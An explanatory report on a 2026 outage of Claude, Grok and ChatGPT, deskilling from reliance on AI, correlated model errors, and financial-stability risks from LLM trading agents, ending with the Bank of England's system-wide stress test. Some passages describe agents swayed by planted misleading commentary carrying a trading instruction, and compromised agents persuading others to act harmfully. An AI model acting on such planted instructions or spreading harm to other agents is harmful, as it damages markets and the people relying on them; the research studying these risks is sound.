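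The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California. They come from the providers' status updates, as reported in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

| Service | Logged trouble | What failed | Cause the provider gave |
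|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | Mythos, Fable and Opus models, on the website, in the coding tools and for other companies' software | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:05 | Website, mobile apps, access for other software, and Grok on X | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:58 to 16:55 | 15 parts of ChatGPT and 4 of Codex | A routing error |

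OpenAI said the routing error lasted from 14:43 to 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI kept the incident open longer while it monitored the recovery, and its status page later recorded another period of errors.

### A shared supplier, a domino effect or coincidence

A shared supplier could explain why Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. After the Memphis outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of its partners and rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, for $1.25 billion a month according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

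Anthropic has not confirmed the connection, though it has acknowledged similar ones before. In *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, Anthropic said an error at an upstream provider had triggered an outage in October 2025. It blamed an upstream cloud provider again on 28 August 2026, six days before the triple outage. One difficulty with the theory is that if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines. A failure that hit both must then have involved something they share, such as a power supply or a network connection.

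The evidence for other shared suppliers is weaker. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's public record. Amazon and Google reported no cloud outage either, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, told ITPro that its services were running normally.

Some people on X proposed a domino effect, in which users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits this explanation, since ChatGPT's trouble began about 80 minutes after Claude's, but the number of complaints fits less well. Complaints on Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. If complaints were proportional to users, ChatGPT would have gained only about 7% more users even if everyone had moved from the other two services. This estimate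 is crude, because people complain more about a worse outage, and one company's software can send as many requests as thousands of people.

Users switch services during outages. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that rival services became busier during one ChatGPT outage, but gives no figures. When ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity failed together in June 2024, a surge in requests put Perplexity over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. In September 2026, Claude users saw an error that meant "overloaded", according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), but that could have happened because Claude had gained users or because it had lost servers.

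Coincidence is more plausible than it first appears, at least for ChatGPT, because OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August. At those rates, there is a 7% to 14% chance that a new incident begins in any given three hours. Incidents that draw 35,000 complaints are much rarer, so the true chance of this coincidence was lower, and it would be lower still if Claude and Grok had also failed for unrelated reasons.

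ChatGPT failed last, so its users can't have caused the other two outages by switching services. The published evidence doesn't show whether ChatGPT's own outage was a coincidence or a domino effect, with users of the other two services overloading it. OpenAI could settle that by publishing its traffic between 13:20 and 14:45. SpaceXAI could name its affected partners, which would settle whether Claude and Grok shared a supplier's failure. The simplest reading for now is that they did, and that OpenAI made an unrelated routing error.

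### Whether AI outages are becoming more common

Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed American complaints over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, disruption days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

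Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, and the other three services for 12 between them. Claude drew almost no complaints in early 2025, so its median for the whole period was probably low, and an ordinary outage in 2026 could easily exceed ten times that median. ChatGPT had only two disruption days because its usual number of complaints is so high, even though it had four of the five days with the most complaints. The figures are better evidence that more people now notice AI failures than that AI fails more often.

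### How reliable AI can make the next failure cost more

A three-hour outage does little harm to an office whose staff can still do the work by hand. But the more reliable a service becomes, the less reason a manager has to pay to maintain that ability. Staff leave and nobody replaces them, the rest get out of practice, and the written backup procedure goes out of date. The next outage then does more harm, even if it lasts no longer than the previous one.

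Suppose a bank's fraud model is down for 20 hours a year. Experienced reviewers take over, so each hour costs the bank £1,000, for a total of £20,000 a year. The supplier then cuts the downtime to 4 hours. The bank lets most of its reviewers go, and an hour without the model now costs £8,000. Outages now cost the bank £32,000 a year, even though the model is down for a fifth as long. The bank may still come out ahead because it saves the reviewers' salaries, but its customers bear part of the cost of each outage and receive none of those savings.

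This loop is much slower than the others, and it runs while nothing is going wrong. It mainly increases D, the direct harm of the next failure. It can also increase the gain, g, because a smaller call centre overloads sooner. The loop reinforces itself if people who are out of practice rely on the AI more and so practise less. Frequent small outages weaken it, since a bank that loses its model every month has a reason to keep its reviewers.

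The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

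| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Number that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Share | 28.4% | 22.4% |

If the share had stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

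The cause is uncertain too. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. Seasonal or other trends could also have contributed. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced when they adjusted for several differences, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

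Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out. Either way, a doctor could miss a patient's adenoma when the software is down, but a habit is probably quicker to correct than a lost skill. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial of this question in Norway, a design that lets researchers choose their measurements in advance.

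The Polish study covers only the loss of practice, because the doctors were still there when the AI was not. A bank that has dismissed its reviewers can't fall back on them during an outage. The study therefore supports only one step of the slow loop, and evidence about staff cuts and neglected procedures would have to come from institutions.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

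An institution that has lost its human backup may use a second AI model to check the first, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four choices, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

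The Google and Writer models were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave different answers to fewer than 0.13% of the questions. So when one was wrong, the other was also wrong at least 99% of the time. These pairs are extreme examples, and others agreed less.

Suppose a bank asks two models what kind of fraud each suspicious payment involves, and sends the payment to a person if they disagree. The first model is wrong 5% of the time. Let r be the share of its errors on which the second model is also wrong, and s the share of those shared errors on which both give the same wrong answer. The share of payments with an error that nobody catches is

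0.05 × r × s

| Second model | r | s | Uncaught errors per 100,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5,000 |
| Independent, and also wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 33% | 83 |
| Wrong on half of the first model's errors | 50% | 33% | 833 |
| The same, but usually with the same wrong answer | 50% | 97% | 2,425 |
| Nearly identical | 99% | 99.87% | About 4,900 |

An assessor who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect the second model to catch more than 98% of the errors. In the fourth row it catches about half, and in the last row almost none. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to freeze an account, has only one wrong answer, so s is always 100% and the protection depends only on r.

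Adding many more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers, and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would typically have chosen the most popular one. The official answers to some of these questions may be wrong, in which case the models were right. But a bank that used agreement among models as a sign of correctness would have been most confident on these questions.

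*Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. Better models can still be safer overall. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and r is 50%, both are wrong on 10% of decisions. If two better models are each wrong 2% of the time and r is 90%, both are wrong on only 1.8%. The better pair is much safer, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the first model, since adding the second only lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.8%.

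### Substitutes, queues and manual work

Despite these problems, backups limit the harm from most outages. A second provider is much more useful when a service is down than when its answers are wrong. Notebookcheck puts 90-day API availability at 99.5% for Anthropic and 99.94% for OpenAI, which means nearly 11 hours of downtime for Anthropic and about 78 minutes for OpenAI. Even if all of OpenAI's downtime had coincided with Anthropic's, a company that could switch between them would have lost service for no more than about 78 minutes. This assumes that switching is instant and that the second provider has room for the extra traffic.

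Google logged no outage of Gemini on 3 September, so people with access to it had a substitute. Some institutions seem to have had little trouble. According to Duke IT's *AI* (2026), Duke University announced a problem with OpenAI's services at 15:11 UTC and added Claude to the notice 18 minutes later, about two hours after Claude's problems began. The delay suggests that losing Claude alone had not disrupted much there. The University of Iowa said in an undated notice about an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini that it had seen no direct effect on its users, and it suggested other tools for critical tasks.

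Most outages are also short. *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (Tomas, 2026) lists 24 incidents at Anthropic and 14 at OpenAI that month, most of which ended within 30 to 60 minutes. Much office work can wait that long, but some outages last longer. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (IsDown, 2026) records intermittent errors in that model over seven and a half hours in March 2026.

The length matters more than it might seem. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 fraud alerts an hour, its reviewers can handle 600 by hand, and the model can handle 1,500 an hour once it is back. A three-hour outage leaves a backlog of 1,200 alerts, which takes another 2.4 hours to clear. The line grows steadily and then shrinks steadily, so the customers' total waiting time is

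½ × 1,200 × (3 + 2.4) = 3,240 hours

A six-hour outage creates twice the backlog of a three-hour one, and the line lasts twice as long, so the total waiting time quadruples. An outage of seven and a half hours is ten times as long as one of 45 minutes and causes 100 times as much waiting. If the bank has cut its reviewers so far that they can handle only 100 alerts an hour, the three-hour outage causes 11,340 hours of waiting, 3.5 times as much as before the cuts. A bank that has had only short outages since the cuts may not have noticed the difference.

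## AI agents in financial markets

When several banks rely on similar AI models, the models can make the same mistake on the same day. Each bank suffers its own losses if the models only sort fraud alerts, but if they trade, one bank's mistake also moves the prices that the other banks' models react to, and those reactions can move prices again.

Financial companies already use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) gives the example of Ant Group, whose assistant recommends investments to tens of millions of people on the payment app Alipay. Besides giving such advice, an AI agent can act on it by placing orders or moving money.

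Researchers have built detailed mathematical models of feedback among AI agents and tested agents in simulated markets, but they have very little evidence from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents published in November, found no study that had applied the standard market-wide measures of herding to agents trading live.

### One flaw in a shared model

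Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start with a single agent at a single bank. (Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own.) They estimate

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Banks estimate loan losses in a similar way. They multiply the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and by the share of that amount the bank would lose.

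The formula underestimates expected harm unless harmful actions are rare, because it counts a month with three harmful actions the same as a month with one. If an agent takes one harmful action a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in a given month is 63%, and the true expected harm is 1.58 times the formula's estimate.

Nagaraj and Lee next consider many agents that run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies build products on. In their example, each agent's own mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm. There is also a 3% chance that a flaw in the shared model makes every agent cause 1 additional unit of harm at the same time. The average harm is therefore 0.18 units per agent.

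A regulator would care more about the worst 5% of cases. With thousands of agents, individual mistakes average out to about 0.15 units even in bad times. But the shared flaw, a source of common-cause failure, is present in three-fifths of the worst cases, so it contributes another 0.6 units. The total is 0.75 units per agent, more than four times the average, and adding agents doesn't reduce it.

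### Events that set off other events

For contagion, Nagaraj and Lee use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of others. Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. At time t, the rate of harmful events at bank i is

μᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Σₛ h(t − s)

Here μᵢ is the rate of events that would happen anyway. The inner sum covers every past event at bank j, each at its own time s, and h describes how quickly an event's influence fades. Because h adds up to 1 over time, Gᵢⱼ is the average number of events at bank i that one event at bank j directly sets off. (Nagaraj and Lee write Γ for G.)

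With only one bank, G is a single number, the gain g. With several, it is a table, or matrix, of gains. Suppose banks A and B both let AI agents trade. Each mistaken trade moves prices, and the agents' reactions lead to further mistaken trades:

| | One mistaken trade at A | One mistaken trade at B |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off at A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sets off at B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If bank A tests its agents in a simulation without bank B, it finds a gain of 0.5, so 100 mistaken trades would grow to 200 in total, which the bank might consider tolerable. Bank B gets the same result when testing without bank A. But when both banks trade in the same market, the first 100 mistakes at A lead to 50 more at A and 60 at B. Those 110 lead to another 121, then 133, and each round is 10% bigger than the last.

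The growth factor of 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In general, this is the factor by which each round multiplies the one before, once the events have settled into a steady split between the banks. Cascades stay finite only if it is below 1. The total is then

(I − G)⁻¹D

where D lists the direct events at each bank and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. This is the formula D/(1 − g) for several institutions at once.

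In the next table, each bank's own gain stays at 0.5, while its effect on the other bank varies. Each case starts with 100 mistaken trades at bank A.

| Effect on the other bank | Largest eigenvalue | Total at A | Total at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 238 | 95 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 556 | 444 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | No limit | No limit |

For two banks there is a simple test. If their own gains are a and d (both below 1), and their effects on each other are b and c, cascades stay finite as long as

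bc < (1 − a)(1 − d)

In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which exceeds the right-hand side of 0.25, so the pair fails. Halving only B's effect on A would lower the product to 0.18, and the pair would pass. A regulator who can influence only one of the two banks may therefore still be able to stop the loop.

The harm can be large even when a system passes the test. If each mistake at A set off five at B, but B had no effect on A, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.5. The original 100 mistakes would still lead to 200 at A and 2,000 at B. An assessor who looked only at the eigenvalue would miss the size of this one-way cascade.

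Nagaraj and Lee's main remedy for contagion is to split the system into groups that can't affect one another. If many identical banks affect each other equally and their combined gain is 1.5, dividing them into two separate groups gives each group a gain of 0.75. Separating banks this way would be hard in a financial market because banks that own the same bonds affect each other through the price, even if they have no direct connection.

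Nobody has estimated this matrix for real AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee say that every number in their paper is illustrative, and they call estimation the main unsolved problem. A matrix for 20 banks has 400 entries, while the historical record may contain one system-wide event or none. Even in their simulation, the results at a gain of 0.95 varied so much that they left that case out of their accuracy figures. They also can't easily separate contagion from a common cause, a problem Dobson and colleagues also had with power lines.

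### Agents that react to each other under stress

Nagaraj and Lee show that using different models, the usual advice for guarding against common-cause failures, may not be enough if agents copy one another more when conditions are bad.

Suppose that no two agents share a model, and that each agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm. In calm periods, each unit of average harm among its peers adds 0.1 units to an agent's own harm, so the average rises to 0.15/(1 − 0.1), or 0.17. Under stress, agents watch each other more closely and the 0.1 becomes 0.6, which raises the average to 0.15/(1 − 0.6), or 0.38. Harm more than doubles for every agent at the same time, even though no two share a model. Keeping agents in separate groups reduces the extra risk in the worst cases, but that risk falls slowly as the number of groups grows. About 9% of it remains with 64 groups.

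The result depends on agents deferring to each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee assume rather than demonstrate. They suggest testing this by giving agents less time or conflicting information. The test seems well worth doing, since it would cost little and regulators would learn whether a variety of models is enough.

Agents can also spread harm through the messages they send each other. In another of the paper's examples, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared software, so an outbreak would die out. If each also persuades an average of 0.4 others to do something harmful, the combined figure is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of all agents. A security audit that checked only the software would have found nothing wrong. But adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that has only been persuaded by a message can also pass on the software infection.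 If it can pass on only the message, the outcome depends on the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, which is too low for a large outbreak.

### Whether AI makes crises faster

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports that Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to make future crises more intense because it can respond to shocks so quickly. Both also worry that firms using AI will come to model markets in similar ways, making their trades more correlated.

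The two concerns reinforce each other in a run, when lenders or depositors rush to take their money out before others do. Someone deciding whether to withdraw has to guess what everybody else will do. If their AI systems all draw the same conclusion from the same signs within seconds, they withdraw together, leaving hardly any time to reassure them. Runs are already fast without AI agents. Fu and colleagues note that depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023.

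Speed determines how many rounds happen before somebody intervenes, but on its own it doesn't change the gain. The extra rounds matter far more for some loops than for others. Suppose a central bank needs five days to act. If each round takes a day, a loop with a gain of 1.2 produces a total loss of about 7 times the direct loss before the central bank stops it. If each round takes four hours, there are 30 rounds, and the total would reach nearly 1,200 times the direct loss unless sellers ran out of things to sell first. At a gain of 0.5, the same change in speed raises the total from only 1.94 to 2 times the direct loss.

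So the argument is strongest for loops whose gain is already near or above 1. Faster reactions could also weaken a loop, as they would have in 2022 if agents had bought cheap gilts sooner than the hedge funds did. Hansen and Lee treat Danielsson and Uthemann's argument as one of several competing hypotheses and consider the overall effect of AI unclear.

### Do language models follow the herd?

To test one part of the question, Hansen and Lee had language models repeat a 2009 laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd if they ignore their own signal and follow the majority.

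In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects every trade, so herding is never profitable. The price starts at 50. When the first trader buys, it rises to 70, because the purchase reveals a good signal. If the next trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out. The asset is then worth only 50 to that trader, who should sell at 70.

In the second version, whoever sets the price thinks there is probably no news about the asset, so they move the price only slightly after each trade. After several purchases, the price can still be below what even a trader with a bad signal thinks the asset is worth, so herding can be profitable.

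Hansen and Lee used four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3, and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table gives the average of the four.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, first version | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, second version | 51% | 97% |
| Bought on bad news and sold on good, first version | 3.4% | 0% |

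The models rarely followed the crowd. When they ignored their signals in the first version, they traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

However, the models avoided herding partly because they gave too little weight to other traders' decisions. In one game, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. A model with a bad signal estimated that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and considered it a bargain. This estimate left out the information from the earlier sales, which was reflected in the price. Combining the price with the bad signal gives a value of only about 7, so the model should have sold. In the second version, herding would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never herded.

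A bank would want its agents to stop missing chances to profit from herding. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would pay, they herded in 47% of decisions in the second version of the experiment, and their average expected winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. This help was unrealistic, because no real bank would know exactly when herding pays. The result still shows that the models' reluctance to herd can be reduced, and that banks have a financial incentive to reduce it.

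Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals, from white for good news and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. A quarter of all decisions then became outright errors. Nagaraj and Lee cite this as a sign that presentation can sway agents, but all of the errors came from one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. The problem may therefore fade as models improve, although a market in which most firms used Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been seriously disrupted.

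The experiment's main weakness as evidence about real markets is that every trader received a separate signal. Eight copies of a model that all read the same news report would effectively share one signal. Each could follow it, and so count as "rational" in the experiment, while all eight sold at once. The experiment also had no borrowing, so falling prices couldn't force anyone to sell. Hansen and Lee deliberately did not study the danger of traders all using similar models, so their results don't refute Danielsson and Uthemann.

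### When all the agents read the same news

Other early experiments were also reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually kept prices near an asset's true value in a type of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran markets of six agents for fifty periods and found that behaviour varied widely between models. It suggests that earlier markets may have looked calm because they contained too little variety.

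*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found an unusually close link between what agents said they expected and how they traded. That could help assessors, since an agent that acts on its stated beliefs is easier to predict. It could also amplify price swings, because such agents may lack the hesitation that slows human traders down.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test of shared information in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between the price and the true value, and checked whether the remaining parts matched. The remaining parts matched more closely among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

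Such correlations limit the benefit of variety. If N models each have a variance of σ² in this leftover behaviour, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the part that never disappears at 0.010, so even hundreds of different models in a market would remove only about half of the variance.

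The link with capability is less certain than their statistics suggest, because their tests treat the 21 pairs of models as independent. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can influence much of the result.

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. As the share of language models rose, the price followed the true value more closely.

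The result reversed when the models read misleading commentary. In each round, every model saw eight comments claiming that its estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the asset's true value fell from 100% under neutral commentary to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

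The experiment is good evidence that the same agents can steady or destabilise a market, depending on what they read. It is weaker evidence that agents fall for ordinary rumours, because the comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and each condition ran only three times. The experiment also measures the effect of a common cause instead of a feedback loop. The comments stayed the same whatever happened to the price, whereas in a real market a falling price would produce gloomier news, which agents would read before their next trade.

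### Simulated bank runs

Fu and colleagues did build a feedback loop into their main experiment, in which 15 depositors, all running on the same language model, decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank. The bank pays the first withdrawals in cash. After that, it has to sell assets at a discount, which leaves less for the depositors who stay. The bank would survive if everyone stayed, but the depositors can't talk to each other.

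The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), but the result depended heavily on the model. The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models and in none with the DeepSeek model. In a second experiment, eight lenders had to decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower. The borrower failed in 83% of runs, nearly always before its first assets had paid out.

These results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's. In the herding game, another trader's sale only provides information, which a model can ignore without losing much. A bank run is different because each withdrawal uses up money that the bank needs to pay its other depositors. A model that never copies others for the sake of it may still withdraw because it predicts that they will.

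The failure rates are probably a poor guide to real banks. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was likely unless depositors coordinated, although most banks also failed under more favourable conditions. The way they recorded decisions may also have added to the failures. Each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and a computer then used that probability to draw the decision at random. A depositor that states a 5% probability in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, even though a person that confident would probably just stay. Fu and colleagues also did not run the game with people, so nobody knows whether human depositors would have done better.

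The experiment is more useful for comparing remedies. When depositors could form a group whose members promised to leave their money in, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early promises seemed to matter most. Across the remedies and experiments, 82% of trials succeeded when depositors, lenders or investors committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This difference may be partly because more trusting models both promise earlier and withdraw less.

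### What the authorities worry about

Financial authorities have raised several of these concerns. In slides on the herding research, Lee (2026) attributes the concern about similar models to Danielsson and Uthemann and to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally. Lee attributes a related concern about market concentration to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers expressed concern that AI could make institutions' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise.

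In August 2026, an FSB letter linked cyberattacks using the most advanced AI, high levels of borrowing and the high share prices of AI companies. The three could interact if a serious cyberattack made investors doubt AI companies' prospects. Those who had bought the shares with borrowed money would then have to sell as prices fell, much as pension funds sold gilts in 2022.

The evidence behind these concerns varies a great deal:

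| Concern | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Borrowing turns falling prices into forced sales | Trading records from real crises |
| Similar models trade alike | Tests on invented scenarios |
| Agents that read the same false news destabilise prices | A simulated market |
| Agents start bank runs | Simulated banks |
| A flaw in one shared model harms many firms at once | Mathematics with invented numbers |
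| AI makes crises faster | Argument |

Regulators could improve the weaker entries without waiting for a crisis. If firms had to mark the orders that AI agents place, regulators could use their trading records to measure whether agents buy and sell together more than people do, and whether they do so more on turbulent days.

Regulators may also be unable to identify who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision, according to a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority quoted in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). This is harder when a feedback loop between two banks' agents does the damage, because that could happen without either agent malfunctioning, as in the official account of the 2010 crash. Investigators would then find no single firm at fault.

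Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has discussed circuit breakers for AI agents, but Nagaraj and Lee's mathematics suggests a limit to what these can do. If an action is irreversible and nobody can intercept it once it starts, no amount of monitoring lowers the chance that it eventually happens. The only remedies are to make agents unable to take that action or to reduce how many agents a single flaw can affect. This conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that nobody can intercept the action. That assumption fits an irrevocable payment much better than a series of trades over several minutes, which an exchange can interrupt.

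For trading, the harder problem is deciding when to stop the agents. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, agents with accurate information moved the price quickly after the asset's true value changed, and stopping them would have left the price wrong for longer. Agents that had read the false commentary pushed the price away from the true value. A circuit breaker that reacts only to large price movements could stop the accurately informed agents, and it could miss the misinformed ones if the false commentary kept the price still while the true value rose.

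## The Bank of England's system-wide stress test as a pattern for AI evaluation

In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms how they would react to the same hypothetical crisis. It worked out what those reactions would do to markets, then went back to the firms with the result. Researchers who simulate AI agents in markets, by contrast, have to guess how the banks and funds around those agents would react. The Bank's crisis did not involve AI, but its method would suit an AI failure that reaches many institutions at once.

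### How the Bank ran the exercise

The Bank of England (2024) wanted to combine the strengths of two older methods. Ordinary stress tests involve real firms, but they typically cover one sector and leave out its dealings with others. Central banks also had models of the whole financial system, but these were poor at capturing how firms behave under stress.

The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and take collateral from both. Together, the participants accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and more than 90% of the market for leveraged LDI funds, which had been at the centre of the 2022 gilt crisis.

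In the scenario, a sudden rise in geopolitical tension shakes markets for ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 115 basis points, the extra yield on corporate bonds rises by 130, and a mid-sized hedge fund fails. The Bank supplied daily figures for about 40 prices and other indicators, so every firm faced the same events.

In the first round of questions, funds and insurers estimated their losses day by day and explained what they would do and why. Banks reported how much they would lend and how many bonds they would buy from clients. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to account for firms that did not take part, and compared the answers of firms that deal with one another. It then told participants its findings and changed the scenario to reflect their combined reactions, with lower corporate bond prices and tighter lending. In the second round, firms reconsidered their plans.

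According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the first round began in November 2023, and the second followed an interim update in June 2024. The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report.

### What firms had not expected of one another

More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo loans as a possible source of urgent cash. The Bank checked this against the lenders' answers and found that over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. A fund testing itself alone would not have discovered this. The banks had the money, but after the hedge fund's failure they worried about who might fail next. The mismatch did little damage in the scenario because most funds had other sources of cash.

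Firms also misjudged how much extra collateral clearing houses would demand as a safeguard against future losses. The median estimate from clearing house members was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. The members had extrapolated from recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already included data from those crises and so reacted less to another one. This mistake was on the cautious side, but after a long calm period, extrapolating from recent experience could lead firms to expect too little.

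The most interesting result is that a rule that weakened the loop in gilts moved some of the pressure to corporate bonds. Since 2022, regulators had made LDI funds hold larger buffers. In the scenario, these let the funds meet their collateral calls without selling gilts in a hurry, and buyers roughly matched the £4.7 billion of gilts that other investors sold. But the LDI funds then wanted to refill their buffers quickly, so they asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes had standing instructions to raise such money by selling particular assets, often corporate bonds, almost regardless of price. Insurers and banks were selling corporate bonds too, and about £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled.

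In the second round, the Bank lowered corporate bond prices further. Total sales hardly changed, some insurers and pension schemes began to buy, and unmet orders fell to about £2 billion. The Bank found no evidence of a self-reinforcing spiral. It did not calculate a gain, but if a further fall in price leads to almost no further selling, the gain (g) at that step is close to zero. Firms' reactions had amplified the original shock once but added little after that. The Bank could not have distinguished this from the start of a runaway loop using only the first round of answers.

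The calm in the gilt market was fragile. Sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to hold at the going terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. Part of the result was also out of date when the Bank published it, because hedge funds had changed position since October 2023, the date of the balance sheets in the exercise. They had been net lenders in the gilt repo market, but a year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a 10% cut in this lending to hedge funds could lead to up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise.

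### A second exercise, and perhaps one on AI

In December 2025, the Bank of England launched a similar exercise on private markets, which finance companies through investments and loans that mostly don't trade on public exchanges. Companies owned by private equity funds employ more than two million people in the UK. Over 40 firms have volunteered, and the Bank has said it will publish only combined results.

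The first exercise covered two weeks, but the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a global recession lasting five years. According to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), share prices fall by 35% and the British economy shrinks by 4% in the scenario. Many of the relevant reactions are slow, such as a bank declining to renew a company's loan. The Bank expects to publish its final report in early 2027. If the method works over five years, it could also suit a benefits agency, where mistakes build up far more slowly than a bond sale unfolds.

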